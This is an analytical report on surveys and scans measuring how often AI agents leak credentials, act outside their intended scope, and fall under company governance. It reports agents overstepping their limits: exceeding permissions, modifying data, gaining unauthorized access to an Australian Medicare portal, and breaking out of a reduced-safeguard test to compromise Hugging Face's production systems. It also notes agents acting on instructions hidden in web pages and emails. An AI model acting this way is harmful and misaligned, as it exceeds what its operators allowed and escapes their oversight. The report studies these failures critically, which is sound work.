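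When Claude Code's settings files expose secrets, both the developer and the software have played a part. When the agent asks for permission to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The software then saves the whole command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, searched GitHub for public copies of this file. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, it found copies in 103,617 repositories, of which 1,994, or about 2 percent, exposed secrets. Claude had co-authored the commit in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro checked for this. Of the scans of code, this one comes closest to measuring agent behavior, because the software wrote the secrets into the file and helped to publish them in about half of the repositories checked, although a person had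 approved the commands.

Lakera, another AI security company, looked for the same file in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and found it in 428 of about 46,500 packages. Of those files, 33 contained credentials. That is about one in 13, roughly four times Apiiro's rate, so even scans for the same type of file can produce very different rates. The 33 files were in 30 packages, fewer than one in a thousand of those scanned. The wording shifted here too, from Lakera's "contained credentials" to "live" credentials in TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

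Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful of these counts in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. Skills are add-ons that contain written instructions for an agent and scripts it can run. The researchers searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace for suspicious handling of credentials, then ran the 3,156 candidates in a sealed environment with fake credentials. Three reviewers judged the remaining candidates and confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1 percent of the sample. Because the sample was random, the standard margin of error applies and is about a quarter of a percentage point, but it does not account for leaks that the first search missed.

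Of the 520 skills, 83 were malicious and the other 437 were badly written. The most common fault, found in 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues classified, was a leftover line that prints a key. A developer adds the line to check that the script works and forgets to remove it. The agent's software passes all of the script's output to the language model, so a user can get the key by asking for it. Such cases make it hard to separate agent behavior from developer error, because the agent reveals the key as a result of the developer's mistake. Chen and colleagues counted skills rather than installations, so their figures may include skills that nobody installed and that therefore leaked nothing.

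Only one of the counts covers text that agents themselves wrote. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found 572 pieces of text that looked like keys, about one for every 840 posts and comments. The agents mostly belonged to individuals experimenting with them, so the rate is weak evidence about agents in firms. It is also weak evidence that working keys were revealed, because some may have been invented or expired. Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, cite research in which code completion tools reproduced thousands of credentials from their training data. The researchers confirmed that at least two of these still worked.

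Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, because code is often made public. When a customer service or help desk agent reveals a password in an email or chat, outside scanners can't find it, so researchers have to rely on what employees remember. Nobody has a usable rate for those agents, and SailPoint's figure of 23 percent is compatible with a true share of firms anywhere from 8 to 40 percent. The best available figure for coding agents is GitGuardian's for December 2025, when developers using Claude Code leaked secrets about as often as developers working alone, but it is a year old and covers only one product. The confirmed incidents are still reason enough for a firm to replace its agents' credentials often.

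## Later surveys of agents acting outside their scope

Four more security vendors have since run or commissioned surveys on the same subject, and their best-known figures are 53, 65, 50 and 76 percent. The figures have gone up and down since SailPoint's 80 percent mostly because the sponsors chose to count different things, rather than because agents got better or worse.

### "Occasionally or sometimes"

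The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals at organizations of various sizes for Zenity in September and November 2025. It announced that 53 percent of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and that 8 percent of respondents said agents never do. The announcement does not account for the other 39 percent.

The 53 percent figure is also narrower than the announcement suggests. According to the summary page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53 percent of respondents said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Respondents therefore seem to have chosen from a frequency scale, and the Alliance and its sponsor promote the survey using results from only part of that scale. Zenity (2026) refers its blog readers to the downloadable report for "the specific frequency data".

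A scale that includes "occasionally" and "sometimes" would normally also include answers such as "rarely", "often" and "don't know". The meaning of the result depends on which of these the 39 percent chose.

| If the remaining 39 percent all answered | Firms known to have had a violation | Firms with frequent violations |
|---|---|---|
| "Rarely" | 92 percent | none |
| "Often" | 92 percent | 39 percent |
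| "Don't know" | 53 percent | none |

Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said in the press release that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He evidently subtracted the 8 percent from 100. But 53 percent of respondents answered "occasionally or sometimes", so at most 39 percent reported more frequent violations. "Sometimes" might generously be counted as routine, but "occasionally" hardly could be. Even the weaker claim that nine in ten firms have had at least one violation holds only if almost none of the 39 percent answered "don't know".

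Probably few of the respondents outside the 53 percent answered "often", because the Alliance could have included them and announced a larger majority. Many could honestly have answered "don't know", since only 16 percent of all respondents had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44 percent had low confidence or none.

A second doubt is that "intended permissions" is ambiguous. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond the task, authority or access it was supposed to have. Its example is a purchasing agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one for a quote. But the article appeared about six months after the survey closed, so respondents may have understood the question more narrowly.

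### Near misses

The IT research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) published a survey in August 2026 for Cequence Security, which sells security software for applications and agents. Its headline finding was that 65 percent of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. TechInformed reports that 29 percent of the 202 respondents described a measurable impact on their organization, 36 percent described a near miss caught before material impact, just over a third knew of no out-of-scope action, and 1 percent were unsure. The 65 percent is therefore the sum of the first two groups. Dasher (2026), in *Agents Without Guardrails*, a post on Cequence's blog, also counts the 36 percent separately from the 29 percent.

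Cequence or EMA seems to have added the figures after rounding them. Infosecurity Magazine puts near misses at 35.6 percent, which is 72 of 202 people. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) puts measurable impact at "nearly 29%", which fits 58 people, or 28.7 percent. Together they make

(58 + 72) / 202 = 0.644, or 64 percent.

The near misses matter much more than the missing point, because they make up over half of a headline figure that many readers will take as a count of damage.

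A near miss can show that a firm's controls worked, as when the help desk agent asks to reset forty accounts and a supervisor refuses. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 38 percent of respondents said that an action beyond an agent's scope requires human approval, 24 percent said that it must be logged, and 11 percent said that their systems block it automatically. Firms that require approval can be expected to have near misses because someone is checking what the agent asks to do.

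But many of EMA's near misses were probably harmless actions that nobody caught in time, such as opening the wrong folder. The four published answers have no obvious place for such an action, so a respondent who remembered one would most likely have chosen "near miss". Only 32 percent of respondents said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, and 55 percent needed hours and manual steps. Since an agent can open a file or send an email in seconds, firms that need hours can't have intercepted many such actions. More likely, they found the actions afterwards and saw that they had done no harm.

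The answers also don't show how many firms had near misses in total. The four shares add up to about 100 percent, so respondents seem to have given one answer each. A firm that had suffered a measurable impact and had also stopped other actions in time would presumably have reported only the impact, so the 36 percent are firms with a near miss and nothing worse.

Some of the press misread the two-part total. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the 65 percent and then says that "Of those, 29%" saw measurable impact. On that reading, only 19 percent of all firms (0.29 × 0.65) would have seen an impact, and about a third of the affected firms would have had neither an impact nor a near miss.

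EMA surveyed technology and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Forty-six percent were expanding agents across several departments and 31 percent were moving prototypes into production. Nearly a quarter had reached neither stage, so their agents had had little chance to do damage, which lowers the 29 percent figure. With only 202 respondents, that figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points even if EMA had drawn them at random.

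### Suspicions and warning signs

Salt Security, which sells protection for the programming interfaces (APIs) that agents use to reach other systems, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. It asked whether an agent had, in the past 12 months, taken an action that the organization "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". According to the company's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 49.8 percent had confirmed or suspected such an action.

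The word "or" makes the question very broad. An agent that solved a problem in an unexpected but welcome way would count, as would any step nobody had approved in advance. ITPro reports that 77 percent of respondents said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed. Most of these respondents could have answered yes if they read the question literally, but many evidently did not, so they must have applied a stricter test.

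Salt does not separate confirmed actions from suspected ones, but another question in its survey suggests how much the distinction could matter. When Salt asked about unauthorized or badly configured servers for the Model Context Protocol, 32.9 percent of respondents had found one and 54.3 percent had found or suspected one. Confirmed cases were about 61 percent of the larger figure. If the same proportion held for agents' actions, about 30 percent of respondents would have had a confirmed case (0.61 × 49.8). This is only an illustration, because such a server is probably easier to confirm than an agent's action. Only 15.7 percent of respondents could reconstruct within minutes everything an agent had done the day before, and 64.5 percent would need hours or days of manual work, so suspicions at those firms may stay unresolved for a long time.

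Even so, Salt summarizes the result on its own web page by saying that half of organizations "have had an AI do something they did not authorize". This summary presents suspicions as events and omits "did not intend" and "did not expect".

Respondents who answered yes also reported what the agent had done. Salt published these percentages as shares of the 49.8 percent, so they need converting before anyone compares them with another survey:

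| Action | Share of those reporting an action | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Made an external API call or transaction | 53.9 percent | 27 percent |
| Modified or deleted data | 41.9 percent | 21 percent |
| Reached data it should not have had | 32.5 percent | 16 percent |

In October 2026, Illumio, which sells software for limiting the spread of cyberattacks, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that counted incidents even more loosely. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that three in four organizations had at least one AI-related security issue "or warning sign" in the past year. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* gives the total as 76 percent and lists several of the items included. The most common of these, at 35 percent, was AI making recommendations that would have created a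 security risk if followed, which can happen without an agent acting outside its scope.

Three items do describe agents or other AI tools overreaching. Twenty-six percent of respondents reported a connection to another system without the necessary approval, 24 percent access to data that the AI should not have seen, and 24 percent an unauthorized action. The share of firms with any overreach could be anywhere from 26 percent, if the three groups overlap as much as possible, to 74 percent, if they don't overlap at all. Illumio's figure for overreach could thus be far below Salt's or well above Cequence's, and the 76 percent doesn't show which.

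### Why the spread is not a trend

The table sets the four surveys beside SailPoint's.

| Sponsor and publication date | Headline figure | What counted | Period | Suspicions and near misses | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint, May 2025 | 80 percent | Any "unintended action" | Ever | No separate answer for either, and no "don't know" | 353 IT professionals with security duties, firms of 1,000 or more |
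| Zenity, April 2026 | 53 percent | Agents exceed "intended permissions" occasionally or sometimes | None stated | No separate figure for either | 445 IT and security professionals, firms of various sizes |
| Cequence, August 2026 | 65 percent | Action outside "intended scope" | None stated | Near misses included, at 36 percent | 202 IT and security leaders, firms of 1,000 or more |
| Salt Security, October 2026 | 50 percent | Action not intended, expected or explicitly authorized | 12 months | Suspicions included | More than 380 security and technology professionals |
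| Illumio, October 2026 | 76 percent | Any AI-related security issue | Past year | Warning signs included | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers |

SailPoint's and Salt's figures differ by 30 points. A sponsor can shift its figure further than that by choosing how to report the same answers. Cequence could have announced either 29 or 65 percent from its responses. The Alliance announced 53 percent, while Zenity's chief executive arrived at nine in ten from the same survey. Illumio could have led with the 26 percent who reported an unapproved connection.

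Salt asked about the past 12 months and SailPoint set no time limit, which explains some of the gap between their figures of 50 and 80 percent. Suppose that half of all firms with agents see an unintended action in any given year, and that each year is independent of the last. Then 75 percent of firms will have seen one after two years, and 80 percent after two years and four months, so the same yearly rate could produce both figures. However, few firms can have used agents for that long by May 2025, so the time window is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

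The difference in which companies were counted explains a little more of the gap. SailPoint's 80 percent most likely covers only companies that use agents. In Salt's survey, 86 percent of respondents said their organization ran at least one. If Salt put its question to all respondents, its figure rises from 49.8 percent to about 58 percent (0.498 / 0.86) among firms with agents, which would close more than a quarter of the gap.

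Surveys from the same few months differ at least as much as surveys from different years. The password company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), 47 percent of the developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after it followed instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. This is only one cause of unintended actions, yet the figure is almost as high as Salt's for all causes combined. It may be so high because developers work with agents all day and were describing something close to their own work.

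The highest figure comes from the security company Trellix, which surveyed 600 chief information security officers. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 95 percent of their companies had linked an AI agent or another autonomous system to an insider incident, meaning one that involves a person or system with legitimate access, in the past 12 months. "Linked to" is a very loose criterion, and the article notes that the figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious. Salt published its figure of 50 percent in the same month, for the same 12-month period.

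These surveys do not show whether agents have become safer or more dangerous since 2025. To find out, a sponsor would have to ask similar samples of firms the same question twice, preferably with a fixed time window and some measure of how much the firms use agents.

### Where the surveys agree

The surveys agree most on modest claims. Access to the wrong data is the only type of overreach that several of them asked about in similar words. The share of respondents reporting it was 33 percent in SailPoint's survey, 24 percent in Illumio's and, after conversion, 16 percent in Salt's. 1Password's figure is about 40 percent, but its wording, that agents "reach data outside their approval", may also cover firms where agents could open such data but didn't. Even the lowest figure means that about one respondent in six knew of or suspected such an action within a single year, and a great many of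 those answers would have to be mistaken for the true share to be close to zero.

The surveys also show that many firms can't check what their agents have done. In EMA's sample, 46 percent could not easily produce a complete record of a given agent's actions over the past 30 days. Among Illumio's respondents, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Salt's survey used the strictest standard, and 12.5 percent of its respondents could trace an agent's whole path from instruction to outcome, consistently and for all agents. Weak records make answers such as EMA's "no known out-of-scope action" and SailPoint's "never" less reliable, and they also make reported actions harder to confirm.

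Together, these results give a large firm that runs many agents reason to expect some of them to go beyond their scope, even if nobody has reported it. The surveys do not support any particular percentage.

### Actions that did harm

Only figures on impact help show whether out-of-scope actions harm firms. EMA's 29 percent is the most useful of these, because respondents had to choose between an impact and a near miss. VentureBeat, a technology news site, made a similar distinction in its own survey and found that 18 percent of organizations had had a confirmed agent security incident and another 36 percent a near miss. In Zenity's survey, 47 percent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

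The 47 percent may include incidents that caused no harm, because firms decide for themselves what to record as a security incident, and some record every breach of policy. An incident "involving" an agent could also be an attack on an agent that never left its scope. EMA's "measurable impact" is a stricter test, but firms could truthfully report it for events of very different severity. For example, one IT manager told 1Password about an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which led to inaccurate reports that took a while to trace. In July 2026, agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

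Some cases would be hard to classify. In June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. It is not believed to have reached personal medical information. One official might call this a near miss, while another might call it data exposure, which EMA gave as an example of measurable impact.

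Figures on harm from agents would be more useful alongside figures for people, because employees also open the wrong files and misuse their access. A Trellix survey allows a rough comparison. Among the 587 companies that reported an insider incident, an average of 43 percent of incidents came from careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users, 29 percent from deliberate abuse by the same people, and 28 percent from AI or autonomous systems. The figures are based on security chiefs' answers to a company with products to sell, and they don't measure how serious each incident was. If the figures are even roughly right, people still cause most incidents, but agents already cause a substantial share.

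EMA's report does not divide its 29 percent by type or severity, so a firm deciding how much to spend on controls can't use it to judge whether the typical impact was the loss of an afternoon's work or of a customer database.

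## How many firms govern their agents: Okta, Gartner and other counts

Surveys from 2025 put the share of firms with some form of agent governance anywhere from 10 to 62 percent, mostly because they asked different questions. In the survey SailPoint sponsored, 62 percent of firms had connected agents to a kind of system that nearly all the firms surveyed already owned. In Okta's, 10 percent had a "well-developed" strategy for all accounts used by software. Both sponsors sell identity software, so their line of business doesn't explain the difference.

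### Easy and demanding questions

Okta's survey covered 260 executives at companies of all sizes. AlphaSights ran it online in April and May 2025, after screening candidates by telephone. According to Okta, 73 percent of respondents were C-suite executives, such as chief information officers, and the rest were vice presidents. Eight countries each supplied about 12 percent of the sample and Japan supplied 8 percent, so the Netherlands has about as much weight in the results as the United States.

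In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders (the managers in charge of a firm's business software) at organizations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Gartner sells advice on governing agents.

The table combines their results with those of SailPoint's survey and the Cloud Security Alliance's autumn 2025 survey for Zenity. It starts with the question that was easiest for firms to answer yes to.

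| Survey | What respondents reported | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | An identity system manages agents' access | 62 |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Policies on agent use that are at least partly documented | 50 |
| SailPoint | Governance policies specifically for agents | 44 |
| Okta | A centralized governance model for AI | 36 |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A formally adopted policy on agents | 31 |
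| Gartner | Strong agreement that the firm has the right structures to govern agents | 13 |
| Okta | A well-developed strategy or roadmap for non-human identities | 10 |

A respondent could answer yes to the first row if the firm's identity system held only the help desk agent's account, even if a dozen other agents logged in with keys that nobody tracked. Another 35 percent said their identity system did not manage agents' access, and 3 percent had no such system.

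SailPoint left the 62 percent out of its press release and cited the 44 percent who had a policy. It also left out the 53 percent who expected to have one later (39 percent within six months and 14 percent after that). The remaining 3 percent had no plans for a policy. Neither question offered "I don't know" as an answer.

The Alliance's two figures show how much the result depends on what counts as a policy. A draft awaiting approval would count toward the 50 percent but not the 31 percent. SailPoint left respondents to decide whether a draft counted, and its 44 percent falls between the two.

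Okta's figures are harder to interpret because neither is about agents specifically. The figure for centralized models would count a company whose single committee deals only with chatbots, but not one where each division strictly governs its own agents. The 10 percent figure covers strategies for all non-human identities, including the accounts of devices, applications and automated processes, many of which are much older than AI agents. A firm could therefore have good rules for its help desk agent but no plan for thousands of other accounts. Okta restates the figure as 90 percent lacking a well-developed strategy, but doesn't report how many have a less developed one.

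Gartner's 13 percent counts only people who strongly agreed. Gartner did not publish how many "somewhat agreed" about governance, but it did for two forecasts in the same survey. Twelve percent strongly agreed that agents would replace applications within two to four years and another 34 percent somewhat agreed, so counting both groups would nearly quadruple the figure. Seven percent strongly agreed that agents would replace workers and another 29 percent somewhat agreed, so counting both would make the figure about five times as large.

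The difference was smaller in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 chief information security officers and other security executives that Okta completed in June 2026. In that survey, 47 percent agreed that they could identify all the agents in their environment, but fewer than 30 percent agreed strongly. Counting both levels raises the figure by a factor of at least 1.6. Applied to Gartner's 13 percent, these ratios give totals of

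13 × 1.6 = 21 percent and 13 × 5.1 = 66 percent.

The share of IT leaders who thought their firm had roughly the right governance could fall anywhere in that range or outside it, since people may judge their own employer differently from how they judge a forecast. A quarter of Gartner's respondents had not started even a pilot with agents, and probably few of them had reason to build structures for managing agents. If the whole 13 percent came from the other three quarters, the share among firms with at least a pilot was about 17 percent.

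Other surveys also get lower figures when their questions use demanding adjectives. Deloitte, the consulting firm, found that 21 percent of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries said they had a "mature" governance model for agents. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, described in ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, 11 percent said they were "completely prepared" for the scale of agent deployment. Respondents decide for themselves what "mature", "right" and "completely" mean, and a careful security manager may set a higher standard than a careless one. In Okta's June survey, German security chiefs were the most confident in their oversight of agents, yet 58 percent of them placed their firm in the lower two of four maturity levels. That comparison is based on only about 26 people, but it is a reason not to treat such self-ratings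 as measurements of governance.

The most useful 2025 figures on how many firms have written rules for agents are therefore 44, 50 and 31 percent, which suggest that between about a third and a half of firms had a policy of some kind.

### Written rules and enforced controls

SailPoint's survey suggests that many firms had a system for setting agents' permissions but no written rules. Of the respondents, 62 percent had an identity system that managed agents' access, and 44 percent had a policy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18 percent had the system but no policy, and between 6 and 44 percent had both. An administrator can use an identity system to give an agent far too much access, so an agent in the system is not necessarily under tight control.

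Other firms have written rules that they don't fully apply. In the survey for Zenity, only 15 percent of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Even if all of these respondents were among the 31 percent with a formally adopted policy, about half of those with a policy had no defined owner for at least a quarter of their agents.

One question in EMA's 2026 survey for Cequence covered both whether organizations required each agent to have its own identity and whether they enforced that rule. SecureWorld reports that 54.5 percent had the rule and enforced it, while 32.2 percent had it on paper but did not enforce it consistently. About 87 percent therefore had the rule, and 63 percent of those (54.5 / 86.7) enforced it. Another 3 percent acknowledged that agents shared or inherited credentials from people or service accounts.

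In Cequence's best-known comparison, 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent said they gave agents least-privilege access. The full answers on access follow.

| How the firm gives agents access | Percent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege, limited to the agent's task | 32.7 |
| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1 |
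| Broad standing access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9 |
| The full permissions of whoever deployed the agent | nearly 11 |
| No consistent process | almost 9 |

Only 46 percent of respondents said their agents run on broad standing permissions that firms review periodically, rarely or never, though Cequence Security's press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, attributes this to all of the remaining two-thirds. The rest of that two-thirds mostly gave agents their deployer's permissions or had no consistent process, which may be worse.

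The 94 percent also overstates how far respondents contradicted themselves. It combines the 48.5 percent who were very confident with the 45.5 percent who were somewhat confident, and a manager whose firm reviews broad access every quarter might reasonably be somewhat confident that the reviews catch most of the excess. But at least 16 percent of respondents (48.5 − 32.7) were very confident even though their firm did not provide least-privilege access, which is a clearer contradiction. About 28 percent chose one of the last three rows of the table, and only 6 percent of the sample lacked confidence, so at least one respondent in five was confident with little basis.

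Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, thinks managers have this confidence because their firm has a policy that people agree to follow, even though nothing checks what an agent does once it is running. His explanation is plausible, but it also helps Cequence sell its products, which monitor agents. The release's headline says that 33 percent "actually enforce" limits on access, but nobody inspected the firms' settings. The true share may be lower, because security staff know that least privilege is the answer they ought to give. Each firm also gave a single answer for all its agents, although it might limit some tightly and others hardly at all.

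Firms also differ in when they check an agent's authorization. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that, in the same survey, 34.2 percent checked it when the agent tried to act, 37.6 percent checked it through periodic policy reviews, and 21.3 percent relied on standing permissions. Under standing permissions, the help desk agent could make all forty needless resets because its role covered resets. A check at the moment of action could compare each reset with the ticket and block those for people who had reported no problem.

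Such a check works only if it considers the task. Business software commonly looks up an account's permissions at each request, and a respondent could describe that as evaluating authorization when the agent acts. That lookup would have allowed all forty resets, so the 34 percent may include firms whose checks would not have stopped them.

EMA argues in its report that the growing gap between what agents are permitted to do and what they need to do is the "direct mechanism" behind the out-of-scope actions at 65 percent of firms. Supporting this would require evidence that firms with least-privilege access had fewer such actions than other firms, and Cequence's release doesn't give that comparison. Excess permissions allow some actions that tighter ones would block, but the forty resets could happen even with permissions that fit the job exactly.

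About 68 percent of respondents to the EMA survey said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped the deployment of an agent. This result is more favorable to the firms than EMA suggests, because a review that can stop a deployment is an enforced control. By this measure, twice as many firms enforced a control as provided least-privilege access. EMA interprets the result as evidence that governance arrives too late and causes friction.

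The Cloud Security Alliance's survey of unknown agents shows a similar gap between setting limits and enforcing them. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, 66 percent of respondents had set guardrails that define what agents may do. In the survey, 49 percent required human approval for out-of-scope actions or blocked them automatically. Even if all of that 49 percent had guardrails, at least 17 percent of respondents (66 − 49) had set limits without using either method to enforce them.

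People who work most closely with the controls on agents tend to be less confident in them. In March 2026, 95 percent of the executives in Okta's survey were confident that their organization could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, and 96 percent were confident that their identity systems could secure non-human identities. In Okta's survey of security chiefs three months later, 46 percent said they could control what agents access, and 45 percent said they could authorize what individual agents do. The research firm Apprize360 worked on both surveys, but the questions differed, so the gap of about 50 points partly reflects the wording. Executives who have never had to find every agent in a firm can also more easily assume that it can be done.

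Among the security chiefs, 21 percent said their firms managed agents with shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and 20 percent said they left the job to whichever team had deployed the agent. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the identity company Strata, found that 44 percent of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents. These keys stay the same until somebody replaces them. Only 18 percent were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents effectively. Including those who were moderately or slightly confident raises the figure to 82 percent, much closer to the executives' 96 percent.

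### Signs of progress since 2025

Okta reports "significant progress" between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, comparing the 10 percent that had a well-developed strategy for non-human identities in 2025 to the 53 percent that had an established strategy guiding AI deployment in 2026. But a strategy guiding AI deployment may not cover identities at all. For example, it could be a plan to introduce an AI assistant in every department, with nothing about accounts or permissions. The 36 percent with centralized AI governance in Okta's 2025 survey would be a somewhat closer comparison, though still not a measure of the same thing.

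The samples also changed between the two surveys. AlphaSights recruited the first panel and Apprize360 the second, which had 292 executives. The second survey also included office workers but had no respondents from India or the Netherlands. Of all respondents, the American share rose from 12 to 23 percent and the British share from 12 to 22 percent. Among the executives in the second survey, 91 percent led or oversaw teams responsible for AI, so they were likely to know of a strategy or to have written one.

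One question stayed nearly the same. Okta asked whether organizations treat their "digital labor force", such as agents and bots, with the same rigor as their human workforce. In 2025, 32 percent answered "always", and in 2026, 34 percent did. Even if both samples had been random, the margin of error for the change would have been

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 260 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 292) = 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. The result is compatible with a modest improvement, a modest decline or no change at all, but it offers no support for a jump like the one from 10 to 53 percent.

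More "always" answers wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. In its March 2026 survey, Okta describes applying the same controls to agents and employees as the minimum a firm should do. In its June survey, it criticizes the one in four security chiefs who treat agents exactly like human identities, because firms built their identity systems for people, who behave more predictably. Both positions make some sense, since agents need at least as much oversight as employees but often a different kind. Okta also concludes from the March survey that nearly two-thirds of organizations apply weaker controls to agents than to employees. The question doesn't support that conclusion, because a firm could also have answered something other than "always" if its controls were usually the same, or if it had designed special, stricter ones for agents.

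SailPoint's respondents predicted much faster progress. If everyone who expected to have a policy within six months had been right, 83 percent of firms (44 + 39) would have had one by the end of November 2025. The Alliance's survey for Zenity that autumn found that only 50 percent had even a partly documented policy. It included smaller firms, which may explain part of the shortfall. But saying you plan to write a policy takes no effort, so the 53 percent who said this in SailPoint's survey are weak evidence that governance was about to spread.

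At a London conference in April 2026, Gartner (2026) announced that only 13 percent of organizations "think they have the right AI agent governance in place", without naming a survey, sample or period. The figure is almost certainly from the survey of May and June 2025, because the percentage and the idea of "right" governance match and the same analyst, Max Goss, presented both. It therefore doesn't show that governance stood still for a year. The new wording also makes the result look worse, because the 13 percent in 2025 had *strongly* agreed, and people who somewhat agreed presumably also thought they had the right governance.

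In a press release of October 19, 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 71 percent of organizations expected to deploy agents within 12 months, while only 21 percent had "agentic AI governance capabilities" in place. Gartner attributes both figures to a survey of more than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives in the second quarter of 2026. This is almost certainly Gartner's 2027 CIO survey, named after the year it is meant to help CIOs plan for. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) gives that survey's size as 2,002 respondents and its dates as May to July 2026. The results that Gartner (2025) published in October 2025 under the label "2026" come from the previous survey.

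The rise from 13 to 21 percent isn't a trend either, because the first figure counts application managers who strongly agreed that their structures were right, while the second counts CIOs who reported having capabilities, whether or not they thought them good enough. ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* describes the second figure only as the share with "AI governance in place", which could easily lead readers to think that four in five firms have no AI rules at all.

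The gap between 71 and 21 percent also overstates how many firms were using agents without governance, because the 71 percent includes firms that had not yet deployed any. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) divides it into 37 percent of respondents who had already deployed agents and 34 percent who planned to within a year and so still had time to prepare. Among the 37 percent with agents in use, at most 21 in 37, or 57 percent, had governance capabilities, and fewer did if some of the firms with capabilities had not yet deployed an agent. By the CIOs' account, at least four in ten firms with agents in use in mid-2026 had no capabilities for governing them.

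## How many agents run without approval

Security managers may undercount the agents that run without approval, because employees may never have told them about some of these agents. Firms with the weakest oversight may therefore report the fewest unapproved agents, and a firm that buys a good scanning tool may report a sudden rise.

Most surveys from 2025 asked about unapproved AI tools instead, a category that includes chatbots.

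Publishers also confuse "unapproved" with "unknown" and "unmonitored". A marketing director may approve an agent that security staff have never heard of, and an approved agent may run for months with nobody watching it. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and programming interfaces, announced that large American and British firms run 3 million agents, and that 47 percent of these are not actively monitored or secured. Its survey of 750 technology chiefs found an average of 36.9 agents per firm, according to an article on longform.social, and Gravitee multiplied this by the estimated number of businesses with at least 250 employees:

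36.9 × (77,000 + 8,250) = 3.1 million.

A few firms with hundreds of agents could raise that average a great deal. The article also puts the unmonitored share at 53 percent, but neither this figure nor the earlier 47 percent measures how many agents run without approval. The two add up to exactly 100, so one of them may be the share of agents that firms do monitor.

*Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post for the agent security company Token Security, reports that 52 percent of surveyed organizations had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents. At the others, it may be unclear whose approval an agent needs, and therefore which agents count as unapproved.

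### Managers' estimates

In the Cloud Security Alliance's autumn 2025 survey for Zenity, 54 percent of the 445 respondents, or about 240, reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. If each came from a different firm, those firms had roughly 240 to 24,000 unsanctioned agents in total. The other 46 percent could have reported none, reported more than 100 or said they didn't know.

Most of the 54 percent probably had well under 100 unsanctioned agents. In a survey that the Alliance ran for Strata Identity in September and October 2025, 58 percent of organizations estimated they had 1 to 100 agents in total. The two surveys had different samples, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless, but a firm with a few dozen agents can't have 90 unsanctioned ones.

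The respondents had little to base an estimate on. The Alliance reports that 5 percent of organizations in the Zenity survey used a single platform for agents, while 43 percent used four or more. The largest group of respondents, 34 percent, said that between 26 and 50 percent of agents had a defined owner. A manager who doesn't know who owns an agent has trouble finding out whether anyone approved it.

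A better-known figure for 2025 is in Microsoft's security report *Cyber Pulse*, which states that 29 percent of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents for work. Microsoft attributes this to a July and August 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not of employees. The figure could be the leaders' average guess about their employees, or the share of leaders who thought that any employee had done it. Microsoft cites its annual Data Security Index as the source, but that index, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), does not include the figure. Its closest result is that 38 percent of the leaders were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight.

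The figure became more misleading as it spread. Microsoft claimed in a news headline that nearly one in three employees use unapproved agents at work. DQ India's *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents* then described 29 percent of employees as "admitting to" using them, although no employees had been asked whether they did.

### Agents that firms discovered

People can more reliably report whether they have found an unexpected agent, because they may remember the event. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals about this in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the past year, 82 percent of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents, and 41 percent had done so more than once. Yet 68 percent reported high confidence in their visibility into agents.

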